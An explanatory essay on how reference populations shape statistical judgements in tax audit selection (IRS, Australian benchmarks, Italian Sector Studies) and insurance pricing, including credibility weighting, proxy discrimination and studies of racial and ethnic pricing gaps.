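Since 1969 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has scored individual returns with a formula called the Discriminant Index Function, or DIF. Staff start with the highest scores and work down. About 29 per cent of the audits that IRS field examiners for individuals and small businesses closed in fiscal year 2023 began this way, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration.

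The IRS keeps the formula secret, but discriminant analysis in general compares a new case with two groups at once. In an invented example, audits have sorted past returns from travelling salespeople into accurate and wrong. Accurate returns claim travel costs of 5 per cent of sales on average and wrong ones 9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups. For bell-shaped data, the score is

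score = (distance from accurate mean² − distance from wrong mean²) / (2 × standard deviation²)

A return claiming 9 per cent scores (16 − 0)/8, or 2. Since e² is 7.4, a claim of that size is 7.4 times as common among wrong returns as among accurate ones. A return claiming 1 per cent scores (16 − 64)/8, or −6, so a claim of that size is about 400 times as common among accurate returns as among wrong ones. Both claims lie two standard deviations from the accurate mean, so they would look equally suspicious if judged by z-score.

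The checked returns come from the National Research Program. The IRS sorts returns into groups, for example by income or self-employment, and draws a random sample from each. Examiners then go through the whole return. Random selection brings in people whom no rule would have flagged, but examiners still miss some errors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS corrects for these misses when it estimates how much tax individuals underreport, raising the estimate from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Some of the returns in the "accurate" group must therefore be wrong too.

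The research sample has also become smaller, and the IRS now uses machine learning to choose it. For tax year 2019, the IRS audited 4,000 returns chosen the old way and 4,000 chosen using models that predict the risk of error and the amount of tax at stake. It then dropped the old method. One part of the new sample, 1,500 returns a year, is still chosen at random within groups, though the models define some of the groups. The other part, 2,500 returns in 2019 and 2021, concentrates on returns where an audit is likely to change the tax substantially.

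The office can use an unequal sample if it corrects for the imbalance. Suppose it audits 100 of 1,000 high-risk returns and finds 50 wrong, then audits 100 of 9,000 other returns and finds 10 wrong. The raw error rate is 60 in 200, or 30 per cent. Weighting each audit by the number of returns it represents gives an estimate of 500 plus 900 wrong returns out of 10,000, or 14 per cent. The correction works only if every return has some known chance of selection, as in the random part of the new sample.

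No correction can make up for a small sample. The old sample included more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, and the new one has included fewer than 500 a year. If a quarter of such returns contain an error, a simple random sample of 2,500 estimates the error rate to within about 1.7 percentage points, and a sample of 500 to within about 3.8. The IRS is looking at ways to supplement the new sample with results from ordinary audits. In 2024 GAO found that the IRS had no plan for judging whether the new sampling worked.

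### Returns as people filed them

Once the IRS has selected a return by its DIF score, it has to decide which entries to question. Employees used to do this by hand, and different employees reached different results on the same returns. The IRS replaced them with a model trained on nearly all the individual returns for the year, excluding those it suspects of identity theft. The model computes an expected amount for each line the taxpayer filled in and scores the gap between that and the reported amount. The examiner receives the three most suspicious issues and may ignore them or add others. The IRS reruns the model about six times for each tax year, so its reference population grows as more people file.

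The IRS therefore compares a DIF-selected return with two reference populations. The audited sample determines whether the IRS examines the return, and unaudited returns determine which entries look odd. The second comparison can't detect a mistake that most people make, for the same reason that a benchmark built from under-reporting cafés can't show that they under-report.

In March 2021, the IRS introduced the Line Anomaly Recommender for companies with assets between $10 million and $250 million. It too predicts every line and scores the gaps, but it compares each return only with others in the same activity code, a label that sorts returns by features such as total assets or income. The IRS puts all the returns in a code into the model and describes this as a guard against bias. This keeps staff from picking an unrepresentative sample, but a code based on size can still put a shipping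 line and a software firm in the same group. The inspector general's published report blacks out the inputs that might tell them apart.

The IRS uses the Line Anomaly Recommender in a limited role, to choose returns on which new examiners train. Experienced staff review the selected returns without seeing the scores. A bigger role could do more harm, because almost half of the audits that an older method chose for the same purpose between 2015 and 2018 ended with no change to the tax.

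### More tax per hour, and more audits that change nothing

The IRS has also built a model that could choose individual returns for audit, using the same data as the line-by-line model. It adds up the risk across the whole return and assumes that dishonest taxpayers usually err in their own favor, by declaring too little income or claiming too many expenses. In a pilot, the audits it chose raised more tax per hour of examiners' time than those chosen by existing methods, but more of them ended with no change to the return. As of May 2025, the IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

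The two results are compatible if the new model finds fewer but larger errors. Suppose 100 audits under the existing method find 80 errors averaging $5,000, or $400,000 in total. With the same hours, 100 audits under the new model find 65 errors averaging $10,000, or $650,000. The tax office gains $250,000, but 15 more people go through an audit that finds nothing. Whether an office adopts the new model therefore depends on whether it judges models by revenue or by false flags.

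The IRS has little evidence of how well its models perform in use. It tested the line-by-line model against human staff in a randomised pilot and the company model on past audits. But it has not measured whether they beat the older methods since putting them into use, and TIGTA concluded that the agency can't readily show that they do. This is partly because audits are slow. The company audits that closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average.

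Later evidence suggests the gap will be hard to close. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the number of AI applications on the IRS's list rose from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries lacked information on how the application would benefit the agency. The IRS's research division also reported losing 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, and the agency had no plan for replacing their skills.

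### What the audit files leave out

The inspector general wants the IRS to feed the results of finished audits back into its models. For example, if the line-by-line model keeps suggesting an issue that rarely leads to more tax, the IRS should change the model so that it stops. This would reduce false flags but do much less for missed cases, because the IRS learns the right figures only for the returns it audits. For tax year 2014, it audited 780,627 of about 148 million returns, not counting research audits (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*).

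Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If a model never flags undeclared tips, auditors don't look for them, so the audit files contain no evidence that they should. Examiners catch some of what the model missed by adding issues of their own, but only on returns that it or another method had already selected. Auditing some of the returns that a model passed is a more direct check. The IRS has begun to do something like this for very large partnerships by reviewing a sample that its model rated as free of risk.

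An audit file can also record an error that never happened. The IRS does 94 per cent of its audits of EITC claimants by mail, and it generally refuses the credit if no reply arrives in time. As Elzayn and colleagues note, a missing reply doesn't always mean that the claimant was ineligible. The person may have moved or may not have understood the letter. A model trained on such files would still learn that people like this one make false claims.

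### Who gets audited for a tax credit

Elzayn and colleagues studied whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS doesn't ask about race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated two estimates of the audit gap, one that should be below the true figure and one that should be above it.

Suppose there are two groups of taxpayers of equal size. Each member of the first has an 80 per cent probability of being Black, and each member of the second a 20 per cent probability. The tax office audits 5 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second. If only the neighbourhood matters, Black and other taxpayers in the same group face the same risk, so the average risk is 4.4 per cent for Black taxpayers and 2.6 per cent for others, a gap of 1.8 points. If only race matters, the rates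 must be 6 per cent for Black taxpayers and 1 per cent for others, a gap of 5 points. If both matter, and in the same direction, the true gap is between 1.8 and 5 points. Elzayn and colleagues checked that this condition held by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

In the real data, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was about half a per cent. Most of the gap came from people who claimed the earned income tax credit (EITC). By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of other claimants. Computers make most of these selections, and race is not one of their inputs.

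Differences in underpaid tax don't explain the gap, since the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underpaid by similar amounts. To look for another cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated the choice of whom to audit. They used the EITC claimants among 71,878 people whom the IRS had picked for research audits between 2010 and 2014, so the true errors on every return were known. They ranked these returns in four ways, two using the true errors and two using a random forest's predictions. Each time, they selected the top 1.45 per cent for audit, matching the IRS's actual rate for such claimants.

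| Rule for choosing EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most overclaimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Most overclaimed credits, true figures | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most underpaid tax of any kind, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most underpaid tax of any kind, true figures | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the goal changes from finding overclaimed credits to finding all underpaid tax. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim. The research audits found such errors on about 27 per cent of their returns and 16 per cent of others'. The rules are complicated, and unmarried couples in particular can break them by mistake. A wrongly claimed child costs the government at most a few thousand dollars. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so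 much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's main selection programme for the EITC looks for wrongly claimed credits, and its actual audits resemble the simulation with that goal.

Most of this gap, then, does not come from the reference population. Both prediction rules learned from the same research audits, which are about as representative a set of checked returns as any tax office has. Changing only what the model predicted moved the gap between Black and other claimants from +1.75 points to −1.26. Even perfect knowledge of who overclaimed leaves a gap of 1.08 points, so no amount of extra data on Black families would have had that effect.

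Prediction errors widen the gap from 1.08 points with the true figures to 1.75 with the random forest's predictions, and the IRS's audits show a gap of 1.96. Such errors can arise when the data fit one group's families better than another's. For example, the IRS uses birth records to help check whether a child belongs with the person claiming the credit. The records of children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack the father's name, while mothers' names were missing about equally often. A father whose name is missing can't use the record to show that the child is his. Elzayn and colleagues call their evidence on prediction errors suggestive because the IRS's formulas are confidential.

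Choosing returns by predicted underpaid tax, rather than by predicted overclaimed credits, would also raise more money. The average underpayment was $10,164 on returns chosen the first way and $5,952 on returns chosen the second way. But auditing a business takes more work. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, and any other EITC audit about $23. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax would far exceed the extra cost. In the short run, though, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns, because it has a limited number of examiners who can do the harder work. Low-income families get so many audits partly because the IRS can do them cheaply by letter.

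### Australian benchmarks in an audit

The ATO publishes the benchmarks it compares Australian firms with. In March 2025 it told small businesses that those outside the range for their industry are more likely to be examined more closely, although it never relies on the benchmarks alone (ATO 2025). The ATO's *How we use business performance benchmarks* gives the example of a supermarket that its risk models had already flagged. The shop's cost of sales was 88 per cent of turnover, against a benchmark range of 71 to 77 per cent. Its directors had not checked sales records against bank records for years, and they had to pay more than $275,000 in tax and $44,000 in penalties.

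The supermarket was 11 points above the range. Being only slightly above it is much weaker evidence of under-reporting, because the range covers only about 30 per cent of firms. Heath, the actuary who reviewed the method for the tax office in 2013, found that 810 of 2,114 larger plumbing firms, or 38 per cent, were above the top of their range. Suppose 10 per cent of these firms under-report and four-fifths of those are above the range. Then, of every 38 firms above the range, 8 under-report and 30 are honest. Heath advised against choosing firms for audit when they are only slightly above the range, and suggested separate red, amber and green bands for the auditors' own use.

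The population behind a benchmark is also much narrower than the country's businesses. Heath's review in the ATO's *Small business benchmarks* records that staff began with 1,328,737 businesses for 2010–11 and kept 403,908 after exclusions, most of them for being too small or too large. They then removed outliers, about 15 per cent of the remaining figures. Heath expected the removed figures for total expenses to be mostly low, because so many firms cluster near 100 per cent that a high figure hardly stands out. This step may therefore remove firms that declare everything, as the filter in the earlier example dropped the honest café.

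Heath also pointed out that an outlier may be the kind of firm the benchmarks are meant to catch. Staff should leave such firms out when they compute the norm, then compare those firms with it.

According to Heath, the ATO gives a firm with no usable records the benefit of the doubt by using the top of the benchmark range to estimate its sales. For the shoe shop with $92,000 of stock in the earlier example, the top of the range is 59 per cent, so estimated sales are about $156,000, less than an average ratio would give. The ranges for the two smallest turnover bands both end at 59 per cent, so the estimate is the same whichever of the two the shop belongs in.

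The benefit is largest for the owners who need it least. A shop with unusually cheap stock and true sales of $230,000 would pay tax on $74,000 less than its actual sales. An honest shop that has lost its records and sold its stock for $141,500, a ratio of 65 per cent, would pay tax on about $14,400 of sales it never made.

### A threshold the firm can see

Italy went further and calculated a presumed revenue for each firm. From 1998 its Sector Studies covered the self-employed and firms with up to €5.2 million in revenue. Statisticians grouped the firms in a sector into clusters that worked in similar ways and estimated how revenue depended on costs, staff, equipment, premises and location. A firm that resembled several clusters got a weighted average of their figures. For example, a bar would have a presumed revenue of €218,000 if it was 70 per cent like a coffee bar, with predicted revenue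 of €200,000, and 30 per cent like a lunch bar, with predicted revenue of €260,000.

Shortly before each tax season, the revenue agency released free software called Gerico. The owner typed in the firm's details and saw its presumed revenue before filing. Declaring at least that amount protected the firm from audits based on the Sector Studies, though not from all others. Declaring less gave the agency a reason to open an assessment, but Italy's highest court ruled in December 2009 that the gap alone proves nothing and that the agency must first hear the firm's explanation.

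Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million Sector Study files from 2007 to 2016. Declared revenues piled up just above the presumed figure, and the pile was larger where other evidence, such as evasion of value-added tax, pointed to more cheating. Their model explains why some firms declare more under such a rule and others less. A firm compares the tax it saves by hiding income with the expected fine and with the trouble of hiding it:

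gain = tax saved − (chance of an audit × fine) − cost of hiding

Suppose the tax rate is 30 per cent, the fine is twice the tax evaded, and hiding €e costs a firm €e²/200,000 in effort and risk. If every firm faces a 20 per cent chance of an audit, each extra euro hidden brings an average of 18 cents, and the firm hides €18,000, where the cost of hiding one more euro reaches 18 cents. If the chance of an audit falls to 5 per cent for firms that declare at least €100,000, a firm well above that threshold gains an average of 27 cents per extra euro and hides €27,000.

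| True income | Declared, 20% risk for everyone | Declared, 5% risk from €100,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €90,000 | €72,000 | €72,000 | 0 |
| €110,000 | €92,000 | €100,000 | +€8,000 |
| €120,000 | €102,000 | €100,000 | −€2,000 |
| €150,000 | €132,000 | €123,000 | −€9,000 |

Whether the state gains depends on how many firms are in the second row and how many in the last two. A scheme in Italy came close to testing this. From 2011, Italy gave firms that met their presumed revenue more protection from audits and promised more scrutiny of the rest. It extended the scheme sector by sector. Firms that had declared more than their presumed revenue lowered their declarations towards it, and firms that had declared less raised theirs. On balance, over six years, reported revenue in the sectors concerned rose by about 12 per cent and gross profits by 16.2 per cent.

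Di Gregorio and colleagues infer that a disclosed threshold raises more revenue than a secret rule that treats every firm alike. They observe the rise in reported profits in their data, but their comparison with a secret rule relies on a model and further assumptions, such as that the reform reduced audit risk above the threshold by enough relative to the increase below it.

### When firms aim at the norm

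The Italian agency had to re-estimate its formulas at least every three years, using more recent declarations. Many firms had chosen what to declare in response to the previous formula. Suppose that, with no published norm, firms in a trade would declare €95,000 on average, with a standard deviation of €10,000. If the agency publishes a norm of €100,000 and 60 per cent of the firms declare exactly that, while the others declare as before, the average rises to €98,000 and the standard deviation falls to about €6,800.

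The next norm therefore stays close to the last one, whether or not the last one was right. The smaller spread can also get honest firms flagged. For example, an honest firm that earns €80,000 was 1.5 standard deviations below the original average but is 2.7 below the new one. An office that flags firms more than two standard deviations from the average would now flag it because its competitors have learned what to report, even though its own business hasn't changed.

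Australian firms can also aim for the benchmark range, since the ATO advises owners to compare themselves with the benchmarks before they file. A shoe shop with stock costing $92,000 and true sales of $230,000 could leave $74,000 of sales off its return and still be within the range, with stock costs at the upper limit of 59 per cent of declared sales. It would then declare about $156,000, the same figure the ATO would assign if the shop had no records. Such returns would affect later benchmarks only after a delay, because the ATO waits a year after the filing deadline before it picks the population for a new one.

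Italy replaced the Sector Studies from tax year 2018 with reliability indices, which it last revised in April 2026. Each firm now receives a score from 1 to 10, and high scores bring advantages such as lighter checks. Owners can still raise their score before filing by adding to the income they declare, so the returns used to build later versions will again include figures chosen to satisfy an earlier version.

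The IRS keeps its DIF formula secret partly so that taxpayers can't adjust their returns to fit it, but a taxpayer can't dispute a comparison with an unknown group. With random audits, a tax office could publish its norm and still learn what firms really earn, because examiners would supply the figures. But small firms need norms specific to their industry and size, and auditing enough firms to set them would be expensive. The ATO publishes benchmarks for about 100 industries, most of them split into three turnover bands, and wants at least 50 firms in each band. Fifty random audits per band would come to about 15,000, nearly four times the 4,000 that the IRS planned for tax year 2021 for its research on the whole United States.

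## Whose losses should set an insurance premium?

An insurance premium covers losses that haven't happened yet, so customers can't prove what theirs will be the way an honest shopkeeper can answer a tax office's suspicion with receipts. The insurer has to estimate those losses from past claims, most of them other people's. Rosa's insurer had this problem when it could price her as a taxi driver or as a country driver and had correct figures for both.

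Suppose 100 cars insured for a year produce 8 claims averaging £6,250. Claims then cost £500 per car for the year (0.08 × £6,250). Actuaries, the statisticians who price insurance, call this the pure premium. The insurer adds its expenses and profit, then raises or lowers the price based on factors such as the driver's age, record, car and address, and each adjustment narrows the reference population.

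### Why insurers split their customers, and why laws stop them

A car insurer charges every driver £500 a year, but half of them cost it £300 and half cost it £700. A rival that can tell them apart offers the cheaper half cover for £350, and they leave. The first insurer now collects £500 from people who cost £700, so it has to raise its price to £700. The cheaper drivers save £150 and the others pay £200 more, though nobody's driving has changed. Something similar can happen without a rival if customers know their own risk better than the insurer does and the safest ones drop their cover. Economists call this adverse selection.

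The case for pooling is solidarity, the idea that people should share costs they could not have avoided. Under the US Affordable Care Act, health insurers selling to individuals can't charge sick people more, and may charge a 64-year-old at most three times what they charge a 21-year-old. An insurer that adopted such prices alone would lose its healthy customers, so such pooling usually needs a law that binds every competitor. Some laws pool only part of the price. According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, Illinois has required each car insurer since 1972 to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, and California makes insurers give location less weight than driving record.

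### A postcode with 200 car-years

Splitting customers into small groups leaves the insurer with little data on each. American actuaries met this problem in workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work. A machine shop could pay the average rate for machine shops, but a large shop also has its own accident record. Whitney argued in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918) that both count as evidence and that the rate should balance them. Whitney thought the problem did not arise in ordinary life insurance, because a customer can die only once and so has no record of earlier losses.

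The weight on a shop's own record is n/(n + k), the shrinkage weight derived earlier for small trades. If the class rate is known exactly, Whitney's formula amounts to k = P(1 − P)/τ², where P is the share of workers who have an accident in a year and τ is the standard deviation of the shops' true rates. If P is 10 per cent and τ is 3 percentage points, k is 0.09/0.0009, or 100. The rate for a shop with 100 workers then depends half on its own record, and the rate for a shop with 20 workers only one-sixth. One actuary, Greene (1918), recalled in *The Theory of Experiencing Rating* having opposed the practice as insurers then applied it, on the grounds that it was contrary to the basic principles of insurance.

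Whitney had assumed that the shops' true rates follow a normal distribution. Bühlmann's *Experience Rating and Credibility*, a report to a 1965 conference of actuaries, showed that the weight doesn't depend on that assumption. Among all weighted averages of the group's own average and the overall one, giving the group's own average a weight of n/(n + k) produces the smallest average squared error, whatever the shape of the distributions.

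An insurer's claims might average £500 per car-year across its whole portfolio but £800 in a postcode with 200 car-years of records. If k is 600, the postcode's record gets a weight of 200/(200 + 600), or 0.25, and the premium before expenses is £500 + 0.25 × (£800 − £500), or £575.

| Basis of the premium | Premium | If the true cost is £800 | If the true cost is £500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | £500 | Drivers pay £300 too little | Correct |
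| Postcode's own record | £800 | Correct | Drivers pay £300 too much |
| Credibility formula | £575 | Drivers pay £225 too little | Drivers pay £75 too much |

Suppose the insurer covers 40 cars in the postcode, so that its records go back five years. If the true cost is £800, the insurer is £9,000 a year short, which it can recover by charging 100,000 other customers 9p each. If the true cost is £500, the 40 local drivers overpay by a total of £3,000 a year and the others save 3p each, so only the 40 drivers would notice either error.

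The insurer can use k to estimate how likely each case is. For example, k would be 600 if single car-years varied around their postcode's true cost with a standard deviation of about £2,450, and the true costs of postcodes varied with a standard deviation of £100. The average of 200 car-years would then have a standard error of £173, so chance could easily account for much of the £300 excess. If both distributions were normal, the probability that the postcode's true cost was below £500 would be about 19 per cent, and the probability that it was above £800 would be about 0.5 per cent. These figures are rough because real claims are lopsided.

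More data would correct the price slowly. If the postcode's average stayed at £800, the premium would reach £725 after 1,800 car-years, which 40 cars would take 45 years to accumulate. The choice of k matters just as much. With a k of 200, the postcode's current record gives a premium of £650, and with a k of 1,800 it gives £530. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook, notes that actuaries sometimes choose k by judgement.

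Bühlmann justified the method partly by a principle of equilibrium, that customers with the same record should together pay enough to cover their claims. Here, those customers are in the postcodes with 200 car-years averaging £800. Some of these postcodes have a true average cost of £500 and others £700, and the average across them is £575. The formula therefore has a reference population too, the postcodes with the same record, and that population changes with the portfolio. If the insurer covered only urban postcodes, averaging £600, and k stayed the same, this postcode's premium would be £650.

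Insurers still use the method. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026) applies it to group life insurance, where an employer's whole workforce has a death record even though each worker dies only once. But *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) argues against the usual practice of using one k for all customers, because some customers' records predict their future claims much better than others'. It also argues against counting every past year equally, because if a customer's risk changed two years ago, older claims pull the price towards a level that may no longer apply.

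### Classes that nobody wrote down

Many insurers multiply a base price by one factor for each characteristic. For example, a base of £400, times 1.5 for a driver under 25 and 1.2 for the postcode, gives £720. The insurer estimates each factor from everyone who shares that characteristic, so it can price a young driver in that postcode without ever having covered one. Characteristics with many small classes, such as car model, need extra care, so Ohlsson combined credibility with these multiplicative formulas, using data from a Swedish insurer.

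Machine learning models don't use a table of factors. If a model uses 12 facts about each driver and each fact can take five values, there are about 244 million possible combinations, seven times the 34.7 million people in the UK who hold motor insurance, so most combinations contain nobody. A boosted model prices a driver who has no exact match from past cases that fell into the same leaves of its trees, and the effect of a postcode may depend on the driver's age and car. An actuary can read a postcode factor of 1.2 off a table and question it, but the small classes implicit in the trees have no names, which makes them harder to question. Machine learning models can also incorporate credibility. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) does this with a neural network.

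An insurer can also leave a fact out of its formula and still charge for it. In an invented portfolio, men cost £200 a year more than women with the same car, and sports cars cost £100 more than small cars with the same driver. A woman with a small car costs £400, a woman with a sports car £500, a man with a small car £600 and a man with a sports car £700. Men own 80 per cent of the sports cars and 20 per cent of the small ones. If the insurer deletes sex from its records and prices by car alone, it charges 0.8 × £700 + 0.2 × £500, or £660, for a sports car and £440 for a small one. Only £100 of the £220 gap is due to the cars. The other £120 arises because sports car owners are more likely to be men, and women with sports cars pay it too.

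This is proxy discrimination, in which a permitted fact stands in for a forbidden one. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) points out that complex models often make the inference during fitting, without anyone intending it. Postcode can stand in for race in the same way where people of different races live in different areas. Postcode is harder to judge than the car because traffic and theft differ between places, and an insurer has good reason to count them.

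### One teacher, quoted in every zip code

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports tested whether American car insurers charged more in minority areas than the risk there justified. They collected quotes in four states for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drove a Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. ProPublica compared each insurer's liability premium in a zip code with the average amount that all insurers had paid out there per insured car. It then checked whether premiums differed between minority and other zip codes with similar payouts.

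In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged on average over 10 per cent more in minority zip codes. In the other states the gaps appeared only in areas with high payouts, where 9 of 18 companies in Texas and 8 of 21 in California charged over 10 per cent more in minority zip codes. California's credibility rule may partly explain the gaps there. If a zip code has too few claims, insurers combine their data with the state's, and if that isn't enough, they may merge the zip code with others that also have little data. ProPublica found that the companies with the largest gaps used this option. Merging can give a risky area with few drivers the discount of a lower regional average, which well-populated minority areas don't get.

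In Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017), James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, objected mainly that ProPublica's study compared one driver's premium with the losses of all drivers in the area. In Lynch's example, everybody in one zip code drives a lot and costs the insurer $200, while everybody in a minority zip code drives half as much and costs $100. A driver who drives a lot should pay $200 in either place, but in the minority zip code this looks like a double charge because the average loss there is $100. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that insurance regulators in California and Illinois also criticised the study.

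The example doesn't quite fit, because ProPublica compared areas with similar payouts and would not have matched these two. But the objection still holds with different numbers. Suppose everybody in the first zip code drives 10,000 miles at a cost to the insurer of 2 cents a mile, and everybody in the minority zip code drives 5,000 miles on more dangerous roads at 4 cents. Both areas average $200 per driver. The teacher, who drives 13,000 miles, would cost $260 in the first and $520 in the second, so an unbiased insurer would seem to overcharge the minority area. The study could also make the opposite error. If drivers in minority areas had more accidents because they were younger, their roads would be safer than the average payout implies, and the study would understate the overcharge.

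ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied, in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), that they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 kinds of driver with consistent results. That doesn't answer the objection, because each imaginary driver was the same in every zip code, while the actual drivers living there differed. They had a better answer to Lynch's complaint that a company's losses may differ from the state's. Nationwide had disclosed its own losses in California, and using them raised the gap for one of its companies from 14 to 21 per cent.

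Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, reanalysed the Illinois quotes. Minority zip codes had 11.6 per cent higher payouts and 35.5 per cent higher premiums. After allowing for payouts and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, they estimated that minority areas paid between $34 and $158 a year more, depending on the company. Auditors usually test whether the data prove a gap, so an unfair insurer can pass if the sample is small. Huang and Hooker reversed the burden of proof, and all 34 companies failed their test, which required the data to show that a company's gap was within a set margin of 5 per cent of the average premium, or $18.51.

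Huang and Hooker also tested whether payouts partly stood in for race. When they added a marker for minority areas to the formula, the effect of payouts on premiums shrank for every company, and by more than 10 per cent for 16 of them. They present these results as an illustration of their method, not as a verdict on any insurer. Their data have the same weakness as ProPublica's, because the payouts cover everybody in the area while the quotes are for one teacher.

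### The "ethnicity penalty" in Britain

*Discriminatory Pricing* (Hann, Lynn and colleagues, 2023), a report by the British charity Citizens Advice, compared what about 15,000 of the charity's clients paid for car insurance, using the spending they reported when they asked for help with debt. After allowing for age, gender and income, it estimated that people of colour paid £864 a year and white people paid £616, a gap similar to the roughly £250 found in an earlier round in 2022. Black clients paid an estimated £297 more than white clients.

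These figures show a heavier burden, but they can't show overcharging, because the charity had no data on claims and its regression left out where people lived. Hann and colleagues also estimated a national "ethnicity penalty" of £180 million a year by applying the gap to 725,000 people. But the charity's clients were in debt and paid well above the average price, so the gap may be smaller for other drivers. Tests with identical drivers avoid some of these problems. BBC Verify collected quotes for 6,000 English addresses and found they were about a third higher in some of the most diverse areas, after accounting for crime and road accidents, according to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*.

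The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, could demand the data that journalists and charities lacked. In December 2025, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues at the FCA published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. They matched 6.1 million policies to the ethnic make-up of each policyholder's neighbourhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They allowed for the insurer's own estimate of each policy's expected claims cost, the driver's age, the type of policy and whether the area was urban. They then calculated what each city's drivers would have paid in a comparable but entirely white area.

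| City or area | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average premium | Premium in a comparable white area | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £352 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £530 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £743 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £599 | £28 |

Without these adjustments, the gap for Luton was almost £300. The staff could not say what caused the remaining £28, but suggested it might come from operating costs, an extra charge where insurers have little data, or risks missing from the insurers' estimates. The £28 is under 5 per cent of the premium, whereas even the smallest gap in Illinois was about 9 per cent.

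The risk adjustment is much finer than ProPublica's because it describes the individual policy, but it comes from the insurers themselves. Suppose claims cost £400 a car in each of two areas, but an insurer's model estimates £400 for one and £460 for the other. If the insurer charges 1.25 times its estimate, drivers pay £500 in the first area and £575 in the second. A regression that controls for the estimate would find no unexplained difference in price, even though drivers in the second area overpay by £75.

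Barakov and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing expected claims with actual claims. Expected claims exceeded actual claims by a roughly constant amount across most areas, and by somewhat more in the most diverse tenth of areas. As a share of expected claims, the excess fell as the minority population rose, which is evidence against a large bias. But 53 per cent of the actual claims figures were missing or zero, so the researchers could not repeat their main regression with actual claims.

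Citizens Advice wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee in July 2026 that the FCA had found the differences "largely explained by pricing of risk" (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026)). It regretted that nobody had followed up with help for people facing high costs. Citizens Advice had proposed vouchers for low-income households, which would leave insurers' prices unchanged and move part of the cost to taxpayers. It also worried that more personalised pricing with AI would widen the differences.

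### What the law lets insurers use

British insurers say they never use ethnicity to set prices. Citizens Advice argues that this is not enough under the Equality Act 2010. A rule that treats everybody alike but leaves a protected group worse off is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The FCA had earlier asked the large insurers about their pricing and found no sign of illegal discrimination in their answers.

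European law forbids insurers to price by sex even where the statistics support it. A 2004 directive required equal premiums for men and women but let countries make exceptions based on accurate data. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exception, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down for new contracts from 21 December 2012. The Court did not find that the statistics were wrong. It ruled that an exception with no end date defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. Insurers could no longer charge young women less for car insurance because of their sex.

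The ruling still lets insurers use some factors that correlate with sex. The European Commission's guidelines allow insurers to charge more for a powerful engine, even if more men drive such cars, but not to base car insurance prices on the driver's height or weight. The ban on pricing by sex remains in force in 2026.

Colorado regulates insurers' models more closely. Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability and other characteristics. Life insurers have had to govern and document their use of such tools since November 2023, and the state extended the rule to private car and health insurers in October 2025. Its insurance division also drafted a numerical test for life insurance in 2023. Huang and Hooker, who borrowed the test's 5 per cent margin, still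 cited it as a draft in May 2026.

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

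### Pricing without the proxy

Deleting sex from the invented portfolio left a £120 charge for probably being a man. Researchers led by Mathias Lindholm proposed a way to remove it, the discrimination-free price. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, give the formula, which for two sexes is

price for a car = share of men × cost for men with that car + share of women × cost for women with that car

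The shares of men and women are the same for every car. If half of all customers are men, small cars cost 0.5 × £600 + 0.5 × £400, or £500, to insure, and sports cars cost £600. The gap is now £100, which is the difference due to the cars themselves.

| Customer | True cost | Price with sex deleted | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, sports car | £700 | £660 | £600 |
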